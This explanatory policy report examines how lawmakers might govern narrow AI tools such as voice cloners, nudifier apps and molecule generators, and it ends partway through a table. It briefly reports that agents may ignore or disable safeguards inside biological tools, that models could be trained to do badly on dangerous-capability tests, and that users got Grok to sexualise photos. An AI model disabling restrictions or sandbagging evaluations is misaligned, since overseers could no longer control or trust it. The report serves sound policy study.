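# Governing high-misuse AI tools built by small firms and academics

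## What are these tools, and who makes them?

A narrow tool is an AI model or product built for one kind of task, such as copying a voice, swapping a face in a video or designing a protein. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many unrelated tasks. General-purpose models cost far more to build. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI spent about $490 million training its Grok 4 model, using 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the record training cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

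Pocket TTS is a speech generator that the Paris research lab Kyutai released in January 2026. It has 100 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the lab credits six authors. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the model needs two cores of an ordinary processor and no graphics chip. On a MacBook Air, it generates speech about six times faster than real time. Kyutai's product page, *Text-to-speech*, states that people who run the model on their own machines can clone the voice in any audio sample.

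Lawmakers have written most AI safety rules for the handful of frontier developers that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Many of those rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and narrow tools mostly fall far below it. Yet some narrow tools do serious harm, and many come from people a regulator would struggle to identify. The most concerning ones copy voices, alter pictures of people or design molecules.

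### Voice cloning

*A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning* (2025) describes how voice cloning works in Tortoise TTS, a free speech generator that began as the project of a single developer, James Betker. An encoder, a neural network already trained on many speakers, converts three to ten seconds of speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. The paper stresses that this sample can be noisy. A second network works out the timing and intonation of the user's text, while the embedding steers the result towards the target voice. A decoder then turns the output into sound.

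A few seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice because the model does not have to be retrained for each new speaker. Newer systems need even less preparation. The encoder in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) accepts a recording of any length without a transcript, and the copied voice can speak a language that is not in the recording. Pocket TTS needs about five seconds of audio, and eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* reports that it reproduces accent, emotion and the acoustics of the room. An early system, SV2TTS, took its embeddings from speaker verification, the technology for checking that a voice belongs to the person who claims it. Since then, according to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), open-source developers have brought the best available quality to models that run locally.

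These tools have good uses. People who expect to lose their speech to ALS, a disease of the motor nerves, can save a copy of their voice beforehand. Developers have used Pocket TTS to build a screen reader for web browsers and an add-on that lets players talk to the characters of a video game, who reply in their original voices. The add-on raises the question of whether the voice actors agreed to this use.

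Fraud is the harm with official figures. In its first count of AI-related scams, the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), but that total also includes fake profiles, forged documents and fake videos. "Distress" calls, in which a relative seems to be in trouble and which can use a cloned voice, account for just over $5 million (SecureWorld, *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*).

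Startups such as ElevenLabs sell voice cloning through a website, while labs like Kyutai and many university teams publish their models. Hobbyists adapt what the others release.

### Face swapping and undressing tools

A face-swapping tool puts a real person's face into footage of someone else. It redraws each frame with the first person's features but keeps the expression, head position and lighting from the footage. An undressing tool, also called a nudifier, needs only a photo of a clothed person to generate a fake nude or sexual image with the same face and setting.

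The body in such an image is invented, since a photo holds no information about what is under the clothes. The model fills the gap with patterns from its training images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a survey of the technologies behind these images, reports that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its training set contained only women. Although the body is fake, the survey describes psychological, financial and reputational harm to victims, and women and girls who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their photos from the yearbook.

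The first of these tools swapped faces, and in December 2017 Reddit users were using them to put celebrities' faces into pornography. Tools of that period, such as the open-source program DeepFaceLab, required technical skill. Now someone with no technical knowledge can upload a single photo and get a result within minutes, a change that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) attributes to diffusion models, which generate images by refining random noise step by step. The paper also cites an audit of 20 websites that charge to create fake nude images of people from their photos.

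Several counts indicate the size of this business, but each measures something different. The investigative outlet Indicator put the revenue of the undressing economy at more than $36 million. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photo. Together these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Ding and colleagues cite both figures. The larger one surely overstates the abuse, since it covers every download of an app with that ability, whatever the user wanted it for. A 2026 report counted nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide, which is probably too low because many victims never report what happened or never learn of it.

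The operators of undressing sites usually stay anonymous. They say that they use generative AI, but not which model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the sites back to the models they use. Volunteers supply much of the underlying technology. DeepFaceLab was an open-source project with direct ties to MrDeepFakes, a site where users swapped technical advice, traded commissions and posted the results. Large companies' tools cause harm too, though a company like xAI is at least easy to find. In late December 2025, users of X got xAI's Grok to generate sexualised images of women and girls at a rate that passed 6,700 an hour.

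Face swapping has legitimate uses. Film studios make actors look younger or match their lips to a dubbed language, and the 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used replacement faces to protect the people it interviewed. By contrast, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, name the undressing tool DeepNude as an example of a capability that society should prefer did not exist.

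### Molecular design

Drug designers often have to invent a molecule because the one they need is in no catalogue. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explain what software for this must do: represent molecules faithfully, propose new and varied ones, and allow someone to check the proposals. In practice, the software uses two models. A generator, trained on known compounds, proposes candidates. A scoring model then predicts each candidate's properties, such as how strongly it would act on a target protein or whether it would be toxic to the patient, and assigns a score. The user ranks the candidates by score or feeds the scores back to improve the next round of proposals.

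These tools need only modest computing power. *SyntheMol-RL* is a framework for designing antibiotics that chemists can easily make. For comparison with their generator, its developers ran their scoring models for antibacterial activity and solubility over 21 million molecules, which took about a week on one graphics processor and eight ordinary processors. *HybridMolGen*, another academic generator, will be available as an online service and as a download that runs in less than 16 gigabytes of memory. Its developers acknowledge that the same method could produce toxic compounds or designer drugs, and they built in a mandatory toxicity filter. They argue for sharing the model widely because heavy computing needs would otherwise restrict this kind of molecule design to rich institutions.

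Biological AI tools are closely related to these programs but work on larger molecules. They are narrow tools, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes or similar molecules. Researchers use them to speed up work on drugs and vaccines. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, counted 1,131 of them from 76 countries for RAND Europe, a research institute, and observed that many need only modest computing power and open datasets. Their makers are mostly scientists in universities, institutes and biotech firms, who publish their work as a normal part of science. The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier assessment rated 13 of 57 leading tools as high concern. The evidence of danger from these tools consists of such ratings and of laboratory or computer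 demonstrations, and there is no table of victims like the FBI's.

### The MegaSyn experiment

The best-known demonstration of misuse came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small private firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases and had never thought about weapons. In 2020 it received an invitation to speak at a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats about how someone might misuse AI drug discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, then took the firm's molecule generator, MegaSyn, which normally steers away from compounds it predicts to be toxic, and reversed that objective.

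The program, running on a 2015 Mac, produced about 40,000 candidates above the team's score threshold in under six hours. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the model predicted that many of the unfamiliar ones would be even more toxic. The team did not refine the list, or make or test any of the molecules. It withheld the details of the method from its 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the editor and reviewers removed more, as the chief executive recalled in a later talk (Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). He has since asked whether the team should have done the work at all.

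The worrying part for regulators is how ordinary the resources were. The training data were public, the software resembled open-source programs, and the computer was six years old. Urbina told Scientific American that the exercise felt no different from the firm's normal work.

A list of candidate molecules is still far from a weapon. Anderljung and Hazell overstate the result when they describe the output as a list of over 40,000 toxins, because every entry was a prediction. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected soon after publication that models of this type cannot reliably judge whether a chemist could make a given molecule. Four years later, Stańczak and Niazi similarly argue that the experiment showed the software was easy to redirect but provided no evidence of real toxicity, because nobody synthesised or tested any of the compounds.

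Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what looked possible in theory failed in practice. She thought rules were premature until someone showed that the software helps to build a weapon. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, said that even if the later steps stay hard, a program that produces dangerous candidates so quickly could speed up the whole process. The two views are compatible. MegaSyn showed that one early step, generating candidates, now took little effort, but it did not change the steps of obtaining ingredients, making the compound and delivering it. Governments were already controlling chemical weapons at those steps before AI.

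### Who holds the model

Two tools with the same software can leave a regulator in very different positions, depending on where the model runs and who can change it.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter outputs, keep records, check who its customers are and cut off those who abuse the service. Anderljung and Hazell point out that many safeguards on use depend on this arrangement. It also helps regulators, because a duty placed on one company reaches all of its users.

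A developer who releases open weights gives up that control. Open weights are a model's learned parameters, made public so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort. Developers also cannot recall a released model, a point Zakaria stresses for biological tools. Kyutai forbids users of Pocket TTS to clone a voice without explicit and lawful consent, and it disclaims all liability for those who do so anyway. The term is sensible, but Kyutai cannot monitor what people do with copies on their own computers. Regulators can impose duties on such a developer before release, but afterwards they can regulate only the individual users and whoever hosts the copies. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real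 people's likenesses in 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger platform.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say who made a tool. It means training an existing model further on new data to change what it can do, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), for example, extends a model that generates video with sound from a written description but did not let users choose the voice. The researchers added one small layer and trained it for a comparatively short time, and the model could then speak in the voice of a short recording. In tests with 30 speakers, it came closer to the target voice than five specialised cloning systems.

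The same economy also produces tools for abuse. Ding and colleagues report almost 35,000 fine-tuned "deepfake" variants of open-weight image models on public platforms, most of them sexual. If a volunteer adapts a company's model and an anonymous website then sells the result, three parties have contributed to the tool, and the richest may have had the least to do with the harm. Ding and colleagues observe that several US state laws against creating such images do not clearly define who along that chain counts as a creator.

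Anonymous sellers still depend on identifiable companies, called intermediaries, to operate their tools or find customers. Intermediaries include web hosts, app stores, payment processors and advertising networks. Indicator examined 85 undressing websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025 because a service provider had ended its contract and the site had lost data it could not replace. Regulators can contact intermediaries when an operator has no known name or address, but intermediaries cannot control a program that already runs on a user's own computer.

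Apart from outright bans, governments and developers have four main instruments for dealing with narrow tools. Licensing requires anyone who builds or releases a tool to get official permission first. Customer checks, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC, require or encourage sellers to verify a customer's identity and whether the purchase is legitimate. Liability lets victims or governments claim damages from a toolmaker after harm has occurred. Voluntary commitments are promises that developers make without being legally required to.

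Whether a policy works depends partly on who makes the tool. Licensing works only if officials can find the maker, and a court's award of damages has little effect on a maker who can't pay it. Customer checks work only while the maker controls access, so they can work for a startup that offers its tool through a website but not for a lab that has published its model's weights. Voluntary commitments work only if the maker cares about keeping them, and most people who run undressing sites don't.

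## Why do rules for large AI developers miss these tools?

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States apply only above a certain size. Lawmakers test for the computation used to train a model, the range of tasks it can do, and the developer's revenue. A voice cloner from a small lab meets none of these tests. A very large biological model may have used a lot of computation and still fall outside the law because it does only one kind of work.

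The computation test counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The thresholds are powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times 10^23 FLOP.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places two levels of duty on providers, those who put a general-purpose model on the European market. Every provider must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a general-purpose model below that line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

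These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test that is easier to check. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set.

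The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and the final text. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. The models below 10^23 on its reference list came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and it did not consider them representative of what the rules should cover. The Commission therefore deliberately set the threshold above most university models.

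A model above the compute threshold can still fall outside the rules if it does only one kind of task. The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include one that turns text into speech and one that fills in damaged or missing parts of images, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. A voice cloner is a text-to-speech model, and an undressing tool fills in part of a photo, so both would stay out of scope even at ten times the threshold.

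Many undressing tools start from a general image generator, which might itself qualify. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The volunteers who publish sexual variants of image models use a tiny fraction of that, so the duties stay with the original developer. If the original developer released the model under a free and open-source licence, that developer is usually exempt from the documentation duties too, unless the model has systemic risk.

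Counting a voice cloner as general-purpose would make little difference, because requiring a copyright policy and technical documentation does not stop anyone from copying a stranger's voice. Other parts of the AI Act are more relevant to narrow tools. Makers of systems that generate audio or images must mark the output as artificial. The EU has also banned undressing tools, and a later section examines that ban.

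### The United States

*California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

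Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

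New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and three-part definition of a foundation model (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state originally used computation to decide which developers were "large", but in March 2026 it switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It has opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November the attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

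Congress may yet override, or pre-empt, these laws. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

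For narrow tools, it matters a lot how broadly Congress writes any override of state AI laws. An override limited to frontier models would leave state laws on fake sexual images in place, but one that covered all state AI laws might void them.

The White House has relied on promises. Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business makes Grok) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the six is a small firm or a university.

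One American rule did single out a type of narrow tool, models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The reporting threshold was generally 10^26 training operations, but for the biological models it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

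### Three models under the rules

Evo 2 is among the largest biological AI tools. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. It predicts the effects of genetic changes and can generate new DNA sequences. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

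6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Kyutai's Pocket TTS, the voice model that runs on a laptop, has 100 million parameters. By the same rule, Kyutai would have needed about 1.7 × 10^14 units of data to reach even 10^23 FLOP. If each second of audio supplied a hundred units, that would be more than 50,000 years of speech, so the model is certainly far below the line. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4.

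| Rule and trigger | Evo 2 (about 2 × 10^24) | Pocket TTS (far below 10^23) | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: over 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | No. Enough computation, but the output is DNA | No. Generates speech, but too small and does one task | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk: a general-purpose model over 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
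| California and New York: a foundation model over 10^26 operations | No. Fifty times too small, and not general | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked): over 10^23 for biological sequence models, 10^26 for others | Yes, by a factor of twenty | No | Yes |

Of the rules in the table, only the revoked one would have applied to Evo 2, and it would have required a report without restricting the model's release. Some biosecurity proposals would require official approval before release, which the section on licensing discusses. No rule in the table would ever have applied to Pocket TTS.

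### The case for thresholds

Regulators who set compute thresholds use computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" and defends it on practical grounds. A single number combines the size of the model with the amount of training data. Developers can estimate that number fairly easily, even before a large training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve computing power in advance. The Commission considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose and concluded that no precise list was feasible.

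Lawmakers also want to leave small firms alone. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company training a 10^26 FLOP model can afford lawyers and a safety team, but a university group with one graphics processor can't, and it might decide not to publish if it had to file reports.

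The strongest argument for rules aimed at large developers is that a developer training a very large general-purpose model doesn't know in advance everything the model will be able to do. It therefore makes sense to require testing and reporting before anyone has identified a specific harm. AEI makes a related argument, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

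That argument is much weaker for narrow tools, because their dangers are usually obvious from their purpose. A voice cloner can clearly be used to impersonate people, so lawmakers can write a rule about impersonation without waiting for an evaluation. On this view, SB 53 and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models can reasonably leave out Pocket TTS, because other laws should deal with it. Biological tools are a harder case, since their makers may not know which of a model's abilities would help someone design a pathogen.

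California's lawmakers acknowledged part of the gap when they found that foundation models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". They also ordered a yearly review of the law's definitions, starting in 2027. But the review is meant to ensure that "frontier model" keeps referring to foundation models on the frontier, so it is unlikely to extend the law to a protein-design tool.

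### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would instead regulate large companies as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers sample wording for a law that would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks would count.

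Critics of computation thresholds mainly complain that training computation has become a worse guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation when a user asks a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Training computation is also getting harder to define. Developers may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run, and a statute has to specify whether that computation counts. Otherwise companies would have a reason to count in whichever way kept them under the threshold.

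Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI resembles banking because the risk depends on a company's security, staff and internal use of its models as well as on any single model. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one by one because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

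Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would not cover most makers of narrow tools. Kyutai, the Arc Institute and the anonymous operator of an undressing site all spend far less than $1 billion on general AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems aside and point out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already crimes. On dangerous models behind the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest a separate regime if only a manageable number of firms can build such models, but doubt that the number would stay manageable. Restrictions on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

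Rules based on the company would, however, cover narrow tools that belong to the largest developers, because the regulator can look at all of a covered firm's risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that has both a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge. A compute threshold would direct attention only to the agent, although the risk comes from having both. Under a company-based law, Nvidia, which helped to build Evo 2, would be in a different position from the Arc Institute, which led the work.

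### Compute and the danger of a specialised model

General-purpose models trained with more computation are usually more capable, which can create more ways to do harm. This link is weak for narrow tools. MegaSyn's list of potentially toxic molecules depended far more on the toxicity data in its training than on the amount of computation.

Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological data to allow for this, which probably helped with a handful of large genome and protein models. But even 10^23 FLOP is far more than a small scoring model needs, and many of the biological tools that RAND Europe counted require only modest computing power. The lower threshold would also have applied to a large biological model with no plausible use in a weapon. No computation threshold could cover the small tools that are open to misuse while excluding large harmless models.

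Voice models are a simpler example. *Small models, big threats*, a RAND paper (Puri, 2026), cites an experiment in which people recognised synthetic speech as fake only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The recordings came from lightweight programs such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters. DeepNude, too, was a variant of a small image model, and copies of it still circulate.

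### What a small computer can do

Puri studied how far harmful uses of AI have moved within reach of ordinary hardware. The two parts of this work support different conclusions.

The first uses benchmark results for more than 5,000 open language models listed on Hugging Face. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. For a score of 35 per cent, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Meta's Llama models improved at every size over the same period. Puri concedes that developers may train models to do well on these tests without making them much more useful. The data also come from small general-purpose models, which can write a scam message but can't copy a voice or swap a face.

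The second part simulates harmful campaigns. Puri took past cases as a guide to scale:

- an email fraud against the network company Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost it more than $46 million
- the spread of DeepNude in 2019, represented by about 100,000 generated images
- a phone scam in which software holds a live conversation in a cloned voice
- a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum

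The simulation divided each campaign into text, image and audio tasks and measured the computing power each needed on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Because nobody knows the exact length of a scam email or the size of the model behind it, Puri ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, then widened the results by a factor of ten in both directions. For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple computer could handle most of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed even the highest estimate.

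These figures show that the need for computing power would not stop such a campaign, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would succeed. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and accepts that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough for the job. The Ubiquiti simulation assumed that the attackers already had access to company email accounts, which may well be the difficult part. The phone scam estimate left out any computation for adapting the audio model to a particular voice, on the grounds that not every scheme needs it.

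Puri's study measured the computation needed to run a model, but some of the laws it criticises, in the EU, California and New York, count the computation needed to train one. A developer can compress a model that took a lot of computation to train until it runs on a laptop, so a model that needs little computation to run may still have exceeded a training threshold. The comparison works better for American export controls, which restrict the chips themselves. Still, every model in the simulation was below the EU's 10^25 training threshold.

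Lawmakers could not simply lower the thresholds, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop a good deal of ordinary research and business. Puri estimated the computation behind five legitimate tasks, including protein structure prediction and the transcription of calls at a 20-seat call centre, and reports that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. The study's own figures contradict this. Writing 50,000 short posts with a 2-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10^16 operations, while the call-centre estimate is between 10^13 and 10^14. But the protein work, at 10^17 to 10^18, overlaps with the upper estimates for the Brexit campaign, which is enough to support the case against lower thresholds.

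Puri considers several alternatives, including software that detects cloned voices, watermarks in generated content and public education, and finds drawbacks in each. Another of these alternatives is to test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as persuasion or deception, and review the high scorers more closely. The regulator would need considerable expertise, because tests go out of date quickly and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. It would also have to know that the model existed. A regulator could reasonably expect to know about a published biological tool, but probably not about the program behind an anonymous undressing site.

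### Where narrow and general tools meet

The argument so far depends on regulators being able to tell a narrow tool from a general-purpose model, and Grok's image editing made that harder to maintain. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users used the chatbot as an undressing tool to sexualise photos of real women and girls. Yet Grok came from one of the world's largest AI developers and could also write code or answer questions about history.

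SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the episode. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was well over the law's compute threshold, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover sexualised images of real people, however many there are. California's attorney general, who also enforces SB 53, opened an investigation under other state laws. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights at scale. However, the Commission could not fine providers under those rules until August 2026, so it opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, did the same under the Online Safety Act.

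xAI limited the feature in January, first to paying users and then by blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It could do so because it ran Grok on its own servers. Having a large, named company to investigate made enforcement easier, but the rules that mattered were the ones about the images.

AI agents also blur the line between general-purpose models and specialised tools. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. Many biological AI tools are difficult to use because a researcher has to choose the right program, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warned in July 2026 that agents could do much of this for people without the training. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites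 a RAND evaluation in which agents could already perform the initial steps of selecting and operating several such tools.

The forum warns that agents may let more people use abilities that already exist, and may help experts design something worse than either technology could produce alone. It does not estimate how likely these pathways are, and the hard laboratory steps remain. Its members sell the agents, so it also has an interest in the subject. It still concludes that making biological tools safe one at a time is unlikely to be enough. Experiments at RAND suggest that an agent may ignore or disable restrictions inside a single tool. Agents may also be able to reproduce part of what a restricted tool does from published papers and open-source software.

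Rules for large developers have some effect on narrow tools when a frontier model operates them. Under SB 53, harm caused by a frontier model combined with other software can count as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. A large developer whose agent can operate biological programs therefore has reason to assess that ability in its safety plan. The forum suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review for riskier workflows, along with safeguards outside the model such as checks on DNA orders.

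This protection applies only when the agent comes from a covered developer. The forum is particularly concerned about open-weight models, which users can modify and connect to other tools. If small models keep improving at anything like the rate Puri found, a capable agent will not need 10^26 operations to train. Someone could then run such an agent at home with a downloaded biological tool. Both models would fall below the thresholds in California and New York, and no large company could see what the person was doing.

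## When is restricting a tool better than punishing its misuse?

The size thresholds leave out most narrow tools, so lawmakers need another way to govern them. They can punish people who misuse a tool, or limit what the tool does and who may have it. Criminal law mostly punishes misuse. For example, police pursue people who commit fraud by telephone, but don't restrict telephones. But governments also restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, and drone makers program their products to hover at the edge of restricted airspace.

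In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell proposed a method for choosing between restricting a tool and punishing its misuse. It has three parts: a description of how misuse leads to harm, a list of conditions, and a way to weigh drawbacks against benefits. The 2025 journal version, which adds Moritz von Knebel as third author, keeps all three.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes accidents. They break it into stages, which they call the misuse chain. Someone obtains the capability to do harm and uses it, the harm reaches a victim by some route, and the authorities or companies involved may then respond. A government or developer can intervene at any stage.

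A scam in which a caller uses a cloned voice to ask for money can be countered at three stages. At the capability stage, the company selling the voice cloner could turn away suspicious customers or check that the person whose voice is being copied has consented. At the harm stage, a bank could hold an unusual transfer for a day. At the response stage, police could prosecute the caller and the bank could refund the victim. Rules about the response can also encourage prevention. American law lets credit card holders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

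The capability stage covers more than the AI model, because an attacker usually needs other things too. Someone with a design for a toxin still has to obtain chemicals and equipment, and someone running a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look genuine. Controlling those inputs restricts capability without changing the model. Some measures on the model only make misuse easier to deal with later. For example, if a company logs what its customers generate, police with a warrant can trace a fake recording to the person who made it.

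Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain of misuse, when more is known about what the person made and what they did with it. A question about how to break into a computer network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and a developer usually can't tell which. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 summary of the argument, gives the example of a rule against generating any text about violence, which would also get in the way of novelists.

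They think that restricting a capability makes most sense when some or all of these conditions hold:

- The harm from misuse is large, either compared with the tool's benefits or in absolute terms.
- Measures at the later stages don't work well enough alone.
- Someone can restrict the capability without losing much legitimate use.

States try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because, once they have spread, missile defence is unreliable and retaliation could escalate a war.

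### Weighing misuse against use

Almost every restriction blocks some good uses along with the bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and estimate it by multiplying two ratios.

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

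The value ratio describes the tool before any restriction, and is above 1 if the tool does more harm than good. The targetedness ratio describes the restriction. True positives are the share of misuses that the restriction catches, and false positives are the share of legitimate uses that it catches. The effect terms allow for partial measures, such as a delay that makes a fraud less profitable without preventing it.

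The paper defines targetedness in words as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in harm, which would give a well-aimed restriction a low number. Its equation inverts this ratio, and is the version to use because the paper elsewhere treats a high ratio as good.

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it sacrifices in benefit, not counting the cost of running it.

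As an invented example, suppose people use a voice cloner legitimately 1,000,000 times a year and each use is worth $1 to them. Criminals also use it for 1,000 frauds a year that cost $2,000 each. The harm is $2 million and the benefit $1 million, so the value ratio is 2. The table compares three restrictions, each of which completely stops the uses it catches.

| Restriction (illustrative) | Frauds stopped | Legitimate uses lost | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Score |
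|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate check on customers | 50% | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 20 |
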